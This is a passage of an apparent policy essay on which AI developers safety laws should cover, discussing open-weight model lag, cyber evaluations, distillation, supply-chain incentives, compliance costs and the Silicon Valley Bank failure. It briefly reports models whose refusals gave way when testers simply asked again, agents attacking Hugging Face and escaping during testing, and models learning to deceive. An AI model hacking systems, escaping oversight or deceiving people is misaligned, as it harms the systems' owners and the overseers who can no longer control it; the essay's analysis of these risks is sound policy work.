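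The argument is weaker if a company only uploads a model's parameters to a public website and people in California download them. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so an American firm running Kimi K3 in Manhattan might meet that condition. But the law places its duties on the developer, which may have no office or bank account in the United States. Collecting even a $1 million fine would then depend on a foreign court.

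The EU is better placed because developers could lose access to its whole market, and some Chinese firms have already answered its requests for information. The EU can withdraw a model, but that would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

### How far behind the open models are

These developers matter partly because their models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a May 2026 finding by Edwards and Emberson that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks, was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

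The four-month estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the real lag could be closer to eight months. CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, at about the level of GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months.

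Hacking ability matters especially for premise 4, because a careless developer in any country could put it into the hands of attackers worldwide. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this ability in open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports a lag of 4 to 7 months behind the frontier for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

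The institute gave the models 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The institute also had the models attack simulated company networks from beginning to end. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

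On the main network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that was not among the best at hacking even at the time. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks, which the headline range slightly understates. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders watching for intruders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

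V4-Pro's low price partly offsets its weakness. A full run on the network cost about $85 with the closed comparison models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could try V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run with a closed model. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 attempts would be 76%. More attempts would not help if the model always got stuck at the same step.

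The safeguards on these models also did little to hinder the testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied when the testers asked again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes another evaluation, in which GLM-5.2 was only months behind the leading American models on capability but far behind on safety.

So for hacking, premise 4 stays true of a new ability only for a matter of months. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, and AISI cautions that the July results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

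### What a few months are worth

Duties on the leading developers can still be useful when other developers are only a short way behind. If new dangers usually appear first in the leaders' models, testing those models gives everyone else early warning.

Suppose a covered developer discovers that its new model can break into software that most hospitals use. It tells the authorities two months before release, and an open model with the same ability appears four months after release. The hospitals have six months to fix the software before the open model appears. If they need nine, they are exposed for three months. Without the duty to test and report, they might have learned of the problem only when the first model came out, or when somebody used it against them.

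Those months are useful only if someone acts on the warning. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but a hospital could not work out what to fix from a summary that describes a model as "better at cyberattacks". Early access to the model, or a confidential list of the flaws it found, would help defenders more.

The duties cannot contain an ability once other developers have it. After four or eight months, the leader's precautions protect people only from the leader's own model, because anyone can download another model that has the ability without the precautions. The industry's worst developer then matters more than its average one, since attackers will choose the model with the fewest safeguards.

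### Distillation between rivals

The lag may be short partly because some followers learn directly from the leaders' models. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic wrote to the US Senate's banking committee in June 2026 and accused Alibaba of distilling its Claude models, allegedly using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. OpenAI suspended some customers affiliated with Alibaba the same month over suspected distillation.

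These are allegations by a competitor, and the Atlantic Council's account includes no response from Alibaba. Other accusations are even weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of two American models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and a suggested resemblance between models is far from proof. In July, the US Treasury Secretary announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property after speculation about how Moonshot had trained Kimi K3.

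If Anthropic's numbers are right, compute accounting is nearly useless against distillation from a rival's model. If each of the 29 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 58 billion tokens. Training a model the size of V4-Pro on them would take about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.2% of the EU's threshold. The rule that counts a teacher model's compute toward the student's doesn't help much, because the teacher belongs to another company and the student's developer may deny having used it.

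The better place to intervene is the leading developer's own service. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased parameters, but a rival can distill a model without access to its parameters. A law could also require developers to look for accounts that extract outputs in bulk, but they already have a commercial reason to do so and apparently still found it difficult.

Part of the difficulty is knowing who the customer is. The Atlantic Council reports that the Financial Times found OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal because the American restrictions on the parent companies did not cover AI services to their subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring sellers to identify the real owners of every reseller and business customer in the chain. That seems worthwhile for access to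 the most dangerous models, but it would be a lot of paperwork for a small firm that wants a chatbot.

If distillation stopped, followers would still have their own research, so their lag might grow without becoming permanent. Nobody outside these companies can say how much it would grow.

### Lower thresholds and tests of capability

The simplest way to cover more developers is to lower the threshold. Covering the leading open models of late 2025, which Epoch AI mostly puts between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would require a threshold of about 4 × 10^24. That much computing costs roughly $4.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. Many more companies could afford it than legislators intended to cover, and the threshold would still miss V4-Flash, which DeepSeek says rivals GPT-5.2 on reasoning tests when given enough time for reasoning.

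van der Geest would combine compute with tests of what a model can do and assessments of its effects on people. She also wants thresholds that move with the best models of the day. Her strongest example is a simple algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud, which discriminated against minorities and pushed families into debt. No plausible compute threshold would have covered it. But it was a harm from one agency's use of a system, so it supports better rules for users more than a different trigger for developers of general-purpose models.

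The earlier objection that capability triggers reward developers for not testing for dangerous abilities is weaker for open-weight models, because governments can download and test these models themselves, as AISI and CAISI have done. In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that lawmakers might reasonably place duties on any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, if they are cautious.

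By the time a government has tested an open model, its parameters are already public. A finding could still trigger duties for the developer's next model. For example, a company whose last model was dangerously good at hacking could have to test the next one before publishing it. For a foreign company, that again depends on whether the law can reach it.

### Duties on people who modify models

Anyone who downloads a model can modify it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a modification can add risk, even by accident, by making a model more capable or weakening its safeguards. A hospital that improves a model's knowledge of viruses may unintentionally make it more useful to a terrorist.

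One option is to place duties directly on downstream developers who modify existing models, for instance to test a modified model for new dangers and report incidents. This is hard because these developers are numerous and range from individuals to large corporations. They often lack the information needed to judge the risk, and few regulators could keep up with them. The EU's one-third rule avoids most of these problems by exempting nearly all downstream developers.

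The alternative is to make the original developer responsible for limiting dangerous modifications. Williams and colleagues expect that some such rules will be necessary, and would place duties on downstream developers only where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This approach fits with concentrating obligations on a few companies, and it works reasonably well when customers modify a model on its developer's servers, because the developer can refuse the changes.

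Placing obligations on developers works badly for open-weight models. A developer can train a model to resist misuse before releasing it, but AISI notes that people with access to the parameters can often undo such training easily. The developer's only reliable control is deciding whether to publish the model. An effective duty could therefore amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models, which would sacrifice the benefits of openness that AISI describes, such as private use and independent safety research.

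### Duties on hosts and computing providers

A state that cannot enforce its rules against Moonshot may still be able to regulate the companies that distribute and run its model. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, which does business in the United States. A law could require large hosts to remove a model that a government laboratory had found dangerous, or to delay publishing a model until someone had tested it. Removal would make the model harder to find, but other websites could host it.

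The companies that rent out chips may be a better point of control, at least for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. At half a byte each, they occupy 1.4 terabytes, so holding the model in memory takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that much hardware, and regulators could require rental companies to check who their customers are and to cut off any who use the chips for an attack.

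This approach has limits. By the same calculation, V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, would fit on two such chips, and a small company could buy those outright. A provider also can't easily tell a criminal's work from a security researcher's without inspecting it, which other customers would understandably resent. A hostile government can use its own data centres instead of a provider's.

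### Investing in defences

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider what to do if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. A second company-based law could cover the firms developing those models if their number were manageable, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. These difficulties explain why they admit to having no "very good answer" for risky systems behind the frontier.

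They most readily support massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Unlike the triggers discussed so far, this does not depend on identifying the dangerous developer. A hospital that has fixed its software is safer whether an attacker uses a model trained in California, one trained in Beijing or a modified copy of either.

A lag between closed and open models also gives defenders a head start, because they can use the best closed models to find flaws before attackers have an open model that finds the same ones. AISI points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has encouraged organisations to improve basic security and use AI in their defences.

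How much people can prepare during the lag between the leading developers and everyone else depends on the danger. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, though many owners will be slow to install it. There is no equally fast defense against a new pathogen, because developing vaccines and installing better ventilation take far longer than four months. A short lag would therefore leave very little time to prepare for biological weapons.

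## How duties on leaders affect everyone else

Some capable developers remain outside the American laws, so the case for regulating only the leaders depends heavily on premise 5, that those developers follow the leaders and do not exploit their restraint. The laws are too new to have produced much direct evidence. Most of the available evidence is about what happens when a leading company moves first by choice, or which companies accept voluntary commitments.

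### Copying a leader's practices

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which makes imitation easier because start-ups can read them for free. It is unclear whether start-ups adopt what they read, and the most specific account of copying comes from a company with an interest in the answer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

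This mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't depend on the simulation's assumption that companies copy whoever is richest. But Amodei doesn't name a practice or a company, and companies may take an interest in a practice without adopting it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get a job at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

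Legal duties might even weaken this effect among the leaders. If every large developer has to publish a framework, publishing one no longer gives any of them a recruiting advantage over the others. It would still set them apart from uncovered firms, but those firms would feel the pressure only if they were competing for the same people.

The clearest recent case of one developer copying another involved outside evaluators. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, to check whether the company kept its safety promises. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In thezvi's view, the access has so far fallen short of that promise, partly because the companies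 have intellectual property to protect. Since OpenAI is also a leader, its promise is weak evidence about whether developers the law leaves out would follow.

Developers that follow a leader's example might also copy the wrong document. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy SB 53, alongside the policy it already had. A start-up that imitated the framework could miss the policy, which matters more inside Anthropic.

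### Who signed the EU's code

The signatories of the EU's code of practice include Google and Microsoft as well as much smaller companies, such as the image-model start-up Black Forest Labs. This may look like smaller firms following larger ones. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21, plus xAI for the safety and security chapter alone. It is unclear why the number fell.

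A small developer below the AI Act's systemic-risk tier uses the code of practice only to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties the Act already places on it. Signing the code doesn't commit it to test for dangerous abilities.

Signatories also have a motive other than imitation, because the European Commission (2025) promised them simpler compliance, less paperwork and more predictable enforcement.

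Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories. A developer can comply without signing, so this doesn't show that the Chinese companies are careless, but it also gives no sign that European rules have changed their safety practices. It is still unproven that European AI safety duties will change what companies do elsewhere. Supporters of EU regulation often argue that companies will follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, because running two versions of a product is expensive. But signing the code is a promise about complying with European law, and a developer could keep it while testing less carefully elsewhere.

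### Safety passed down the supply chain

A covered developer can also influence the companies that build on its models, by writing precautions into its contracts or refusing access to customers that ignore them. The best support for this influence is theoretical, and the same theory implies that badly placed rules carry risks.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a supply chain with two companies. A generalist creates a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They move in this order:

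1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model to some level of safety, or walks away.
4. The specialist improves the model's safety further, or walks away.
5. The companies share the revenue. If either walked away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies invest in, and customers pay for it. If the generalist reaches level x and the specialist raises it to y, the product earns y. With an equal split of the revenue, the profits are

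generalist: y/2 − x²

specialist: y/2 − (y − x)²

Because each company's cost rises with the square of its improvement, the first improvements are cheap and later ones are expensive. Without regulation, each company stops after adding 0.25, since any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.5. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever level it starts from, so the generalist invests nothing. The specialist does all the work and barely breaks even, and safety falls to 0.49.

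Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. With an equal revenue split, it happens for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, so a weak rule could reduce safety by up to a quarter of its original level. They prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. In their own worked example, the companies choose the split that maximises their combined profit under the rule, which gives the generalist about 88% of the revenue and leaves the specialist with no profit.

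Their other main result is much more encouraging. If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the finished product, each company adds 0.5. The product becomes twice as safe as without regulation, and each company earns 0.25, a third more than before.

The companies could not have managed this with a verbal agreement. Once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist could earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, and the generalist would be left with 0.125. A generalist that expected this would invest less. The rules solve the problem because each company can rely on the other to do its part.

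With an equal split throughout, the four cases compare as follows:

| Minimum levels | Generalist reaches | Product reaches | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Generalist 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Generalist 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

SB 53 imposes duties on the companies that train the largest models but not on most of the businesses that adapt them, so it resembles a minimum for the generalist alone. In this simple version, such a minimum does not backfire. Setting it at 0.5 raises the product from 0.5 to 0.75, because the specialist still adds 0.25. The generalist's profit falls by a third, but the specialist's rises by two-thirds. A minimum above about 0.68 would make the generalist withdraw unless it could negotiate a larger share.

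Laufer and colleagues' model therefore supports regulating leading developers (generalists) rather than only the businesses that use their models (specialists), but not regulating those developers alone. They warn that rules for generalists alone may give specialists a "free pass" to profit from risky uses. In an example with three specialists, regulating only the generalist made all three products slightly safer, and adding a rule for specialists improved the safety of the least safe one.

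In another version of the model, companies invest in both safety and performance. When it is very costly for the same company to improve both, a rule that applies only to the generalist leads the generalist to work on safety and the specialist to stop contributing to safety and work only on performance.

Influence works very differently in the supply chain than in the network simulation. Simulated developers copy richer rivals without looking ahead, and a committed hub can change how its neighbours behave. In the supply chain, each company anticipates what the other will do, so one company's guaranteed safety can give the other a reason to do less. Even when a rule on the generalist succeeds, the specialist receives a safer model to work on but does not become more careful itself.

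The earlier maps of business ties mostly show companies that work together, so they fit this model better than the simulation. But the model has only one generalist, while a real specialist that disliked a covered developer's terms could download an open-weight AI model instead. The model also assumes that specialists can only add safety, although people who modify open models can often remove it. It therefore can't show whether premise 5 holds for rivals, or for customers who are free to leave.

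### Auditors, standards and lessons from incidents

Leaders might also pay for safety tools that everyone else can later use. An auditor that has gained experience at OpenAI could probably check a start-up more cheaply, and a small company could adopt a standard that it lacked the staff to write. This too is only an argument, and audits could instead become more expensive for start-ups, because qualified auditors are scarce and the largest developers may hire most of them.

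President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. This voluntary commitment is the main attempt at common practice in the United States. Each company should control its models during training and use, and have an internal team check those controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees the process.

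The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord provides no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its controls also do not appear to apply to the rest of the industry, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories later agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. If each company writes its own standards, smaller firms will have six sets and no obvious one to follow.

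There is better evidence that developers, at least the leading ones, learn from one another's incidents. Amodei cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one of his two reasons for wanting slower progress, and argues that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. Three of the accord's signatories had also disclosed incidents in their own tests before promising to stop their models from hacking other systems.

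Public detail about the July attack made this kind of learning easier, though that detail did not come from SB 53's narrow reporting duty. A broader duty could also help developers the law doesn't cover, since anyone can read a public report, not just the company's customers and rivals. A confidential report to a state office would help them much less. Amodei also welcomes a new incident hotline between the United States and China, which might carry warnings to developers that American law can't reach, if Beijing passes them on.

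### Customers, staff and a shrinking lead

Customers may leave a covered developer for rivals whose models refuse fewer requests or come out sooner. How much this leakage matters depends on how risky those rivals are. Suppose covered developers serve 90% of customers, and their duties halve the risk per customer. If uncovered developers are as risky as covered ones were before the law, the benefit disappears only when all the covered developers' customers leave. If uncovered developers are three times as risky as that, it disappears when a fifth of those customers leave.

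Customers can switch developers quickly. Meta lost its entire share of open-model use on OpenRouter within a year, though nothing suggests that safety duties caused the loss. No measurements yet support the claim that such duties would drive customers away.

Staff might move toward more careful companies or away from them. In Amodei's story about recruitment, people choose the more careful company, but the story would not include an engineer who left because safety reviews were tiresome.

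Duties on leaders could also make them less careful in other ways by narrowing their lead. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival and chooses to spend two of those months on voluntary tests. A law then requires three months of additional testing from the developer but not from the rival. With only three months of its lead left, the developer might drop its voluntary tests, and the law would have increased total testing by one month instead of three.

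There is some evidence that leaders are more careful when they are ahead. Anthropic's promise to pause now depends on having a significant lead. Amodei presents his slowdown as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. He also insists that the slowdown must not let China overtake, and backs restrictions on chips and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers only weak support for the idea.

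A law that binds all the close competitors doesn't change the gaps between them, so this problem mainly concerns developers that are only months behind and aren't covered. Leaders may also make those developers hurry, regardless of what the law requires. Amodei says that the leading company can pull others towards safer practices more strongly, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

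Finally, a firm that the rules don't cover might treat its exemption as approval. Its managers could truthfully tell customers that they comply with every safety law that applies to them, even if none does. The EU's list of signatories could cause similar confusion, because customers may not know that the safety chapter is irrelevant to most of the small companies on the list. But no firm is known to have become less careful for this reason.

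### What leaders expect of one another

The September calls for a slowdown are evidence of how far leading companies trust competitors to follow their example. Anthropic adopted outside evaluators on its own, although it also asked governments to require them of other frontier companies. It did not offer to slow down on its own. Amodei wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where competitors could not easily make such an agreement lawfully. He also wanted governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

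He therefore seems to expect rivals to copy a precaution that barely slows them, but not one that could delay them by months. In his November essay, he proposed legislation with independent audits and limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. If the leader most committed to setting an example still wants a law to bind its closest rivals, it would be optimistic to expect more distant rivals to follow that example without a law.

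Altman agreed that the industry should slow down. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk also supported the call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce the danger from public use, but not from agents that escape during testing.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI development. Chinese laboratories have a commercial incentive to ignore the leading American developers' example, and if they share the newspaper's view, they also have a reason to resist it.

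These calls may not reflect what anyone sincerely expects. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that preserve everyone's current position. Baker Botts notes that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for a "moat" against competitors.

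Laufer and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation for why companies ask for regulation. In their model, two companies can profit from a rule that binds them both, and they may ask for one because they can't trust each other's promises. The companies in the model are partners, but rival developers in the early race can't trust each other's promises either.

The signatories of the White House accord committed to adopting its controls whether or not anyone requires them, and said it "may make sense" to put them into law later, according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But audits and board committees cost a large company very little compared with a delay to its next model, so the accord fits the pattern of Amodei's proposals.

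Some large companies still stayed out of the accord. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the EU's code, which makes it easier to comply with a binding law, while Meta is not a signatory to that code. The companies' reasons are unknown, but they would not have divided this way if they were simply following the leaders' example. When the White House met the signatories on 3 December, more than two months after the ceremony, CNA listed the same six, with SpaceX in place of xAI.

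## What it costs to include or exempt smaller developers

There may be a good case for giving the leading developers the heaviest duties even if nobody follows their example. The case depends on whether the same duties would cost more, or achieve less, if they also applied to small developers.

### Fixed costs

Part of the cost of complying with a safety law is the same for any company. A safety framework takes about as long to write for a model with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. If a law's duties cost $2 million a year, a firm with $10 million in annual revenue spends 20% of it on them, and a firm with $10 billion spends 0.02%.

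The $2 million is only an illustration, but it would pay for just two good AI engineers for a year at $1 million each, the rough benchmark Thomas (2026) uses in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Appenzeller and Perault, who want to spare start-ups, call compliance costs steep but don't estimate them. Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure to be fairly cheap because developers already produce much of the information for their own use. Their reasoning is more convincing for a large laboratory with a testing team than for a start-up that would have to hire one.

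For firms funded mainly by investors, training cost is a better measure of the burden than revenue. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million, so duties costing $2 million would add less than 2%. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, they would add about 18%. At 10^23, where the EU's lighter duties usually begin, the run costs about $112,000, and the same $2 million would be about 18 times that.

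Fixed costs are a good reason not to impose heavy duties on everyone who trains a general-purpose model. But they do little to justify SB 53's revenue test, because the only developers it excuses have already found the money to pay for an enormous training run. The risk of delay may justify the test better. A start-up that spends $5 million a month and has nothing to sell loses $5 million for every month that a safety duty holds up its first release.

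### What happened after the EU's data protection law

If uniform rules favour large firms, the effect should be visible in other industries. One example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose main duties apply to companies of every size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites' use of these vendors for EU residents fell by 15%, and the market became more concentrated. An earlier version of the study, *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), found that relative concentration rose by 17% because websites were more likely to drop smaller vendors.

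*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased and most vendors lost market share. The longer period matters because a drop in the first week might not have lasted.

This is decent evidence that uniform rules can help the largest firms, but it doesn't show that compliance costs were the reason. In slides about their study, Johnson and colleagues give two ways privacy rules could hurt competition. Larger vendors have more resources for compliance, and websites may prefer larger vendors because their products are better. An exemption for small vendors would have helped with the cost of compliance, but it would have done little for a vendor whose customers cut their list of suppliers and kept the best-known names.

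AI customers might behave similarly. A hospital choosing between a large developer with an independent audit and an exempt start-up without one may well choose the large developer. The start-up would then lose a customer because of the exemption that saved it money.

### Too few experts

Regulators also have to supervise every additional company a law covers. A regulator with 20 good AI engineers could assign four to each of five developers. With 105 developers, each engineer would have to supervise about five.

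Hiring more officials is difficult on government pay. Thomas observes that Congress doesn't write laws that let civil servants earn $1 million. He would give most of the supervision to a body funded by a levy on companies that provide computing power. That would help, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think officials' time and technical competence would be scarce even with unlimited funding.

Even reading reports can be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US government's cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits probably far exceed this cost. Still, legislators who require reports from thousands of small companies should plan for who will read them.

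### A light baseline for everyone

Some people would put at least a few duties on every developer, because a dangerous model does the same harm whoever built it. These could be duties with low fixed costs. Incident reporting costs a developer money mainly when it has an incident, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking for more documentation only for more severe incidents. Protecting employees who report dangers also costs an honest company almost nothing.

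Such a baseline would also help a regulator decide which small developers to examine more closely. That seems to me the best argument for it, as long as nobody expects complete reporting. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance is sometimes low even when reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines.

All of this is a reason to give smaller developers some duties, even if the largest developers have the heaviest ones. SB 53 gives none to developers that train only models below 10^26 FLOP.

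### Rules for uses

Appenzeller and Perault would rather regulate how people use AI than how developers build it. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race does the same wrong whether it uses a small model or a large one. Rules about lending would cover both cases, and start-ups could experiment with models without asking permission.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on how AI is used can cost more in total, because far more companies use AI than develop it. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required companies, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions materially affected someone's access to things like jobs, loans or health care. On a plausible reading, a company that advertised a job on social media would have needed an assessment, because the site's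 algorithm decides who sees the ad.

That is a good objection to HB 1709, but a narrower law could cover only the final decision about a job or a loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that impact assessments might be reasonable for some such decisions.

Their other objection is harder to answer. Customers usually can't detect that a model learned to deceive people during training, and rules for customers can't prevent an agent from escaping before the developer has any. Rules on how customers use models are a sensible way to help address ordinary harms, but they can't replace duties on the developers of the most capable models.

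### Who writes the rules

A regime built around five or ten companies may give those companies a lot of influence over it. They know more about the technology than the regulator does, and they can offer its staff better-paid jobs. They might support expensive rules that they already meet but newcomers can't afford.

This danger is greatest when the companies write the rules themselves. Thomas proposes an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that makes and enforces rules for American securities firms under government supervision. He admits that established developers would want to set the membership criteria to their own advantage, since these would determine who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules.

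His main safeguards are:

- a government supervisor, not the industry body, sets the membership threshold and must approve every rule;
- independent board members outnumber those from industry, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public and 10 industry members;
- developers elect their representatives jointly, so that no company owns a seat.

Thomas also wants start-ups that build frontier models to be members, so that someone represents their interests. He thinks the cost of taking part is tiny compared with what they spend on computing. An exemption can leave a young company without a vote on rules it will have to follow once it grows.

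An advantage of exempting small developers is that the rules do less to protect established companies from start-ups. Expensive rules give that protection only if newcomers have to follow them too, so the leading companies would gain more from a law that imposed the same compliance costs on everyone than from one with a high threshold.

### Does a sharp line discourage growth?

French firms cluster just below 50 employees, as described earlier, and AI developers might likewise avoid growing past a threshold. Their incentive to do so depends on where the threshold lies. If a firm keeps 20% of its revenue as profit and crossing the threshold costs it $2 million a year, that cost equals its profit on $10 million of sales, which is a larger share of total profit for a small firm than for a large one.

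With a threshold of $500 million, the firm is better off than it was just below the threshold once its revenue passes $510 million. With a threshold of $5 million, as in a Colorado proposal that Appenzeller and Perault mention, the firm would have to triple its revenue to $15 million before it was better off. A sharp cutoff is therefore a serious problem mainly when the threshold is low.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

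American bank supervision has used size thresholds for years, and Ball and Ramakrishnan cite financial regulation as a model for AI. They point out that a lapse in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, and they think the same is true of AI developers.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply them to companies with at least $100 billion. A year later, the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories and gave the lowest category the lightest duties.

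Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. It was above the old threshold throughout and below the new one when it failed. It was still subject to some requirements. The Federal Reserve first listed it in the lowest of the four categories in November 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*.

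On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it was selling securities and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the day after that. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Two days later, federal authorities used an exception for systemic risk to guarantee even its uninsured deposits, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2023) explains, although the bank had been below the threshold for systemic importance.

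The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own role that April. Among other things, its staff worked out which rules would have applied to SVB without the changes of 2018 and 2019:

- SVB would have faced its first stress test by supervisors in 2020. Under the new rules, the first would have been in 2024, a year after the bank failed.
- It would have had to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. In February 2023 it would have been about $14 billion short.
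- It would have had to count unrealised losses on some of its securities, which would have cut its main capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1% to 10.4%.

The rule on easily sold assets would have applied in full because SVB had more than $10 billion in foreign exposure, not because it had passed $50 billion. The Federal Reserve says the bank might have limited its size and foreign exposure to avoid such rules.

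Another $14 billion would have covered only about a third of the withdrawals on 9 March. Stricter rules would have had to work earlier, by making SVB's managers run a different kind of bank. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concludes that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

The review attributes SVB's failure first to its managers and directors, then to supervisors who underestimated the bank's weaknesses and were slow to make it fix them. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The last of the four main findings covers both the new thresholds and a less assertive style of supervision. The two were connected, because supervisors didn't want to seem to be applying large-bank standards to smaller banks.

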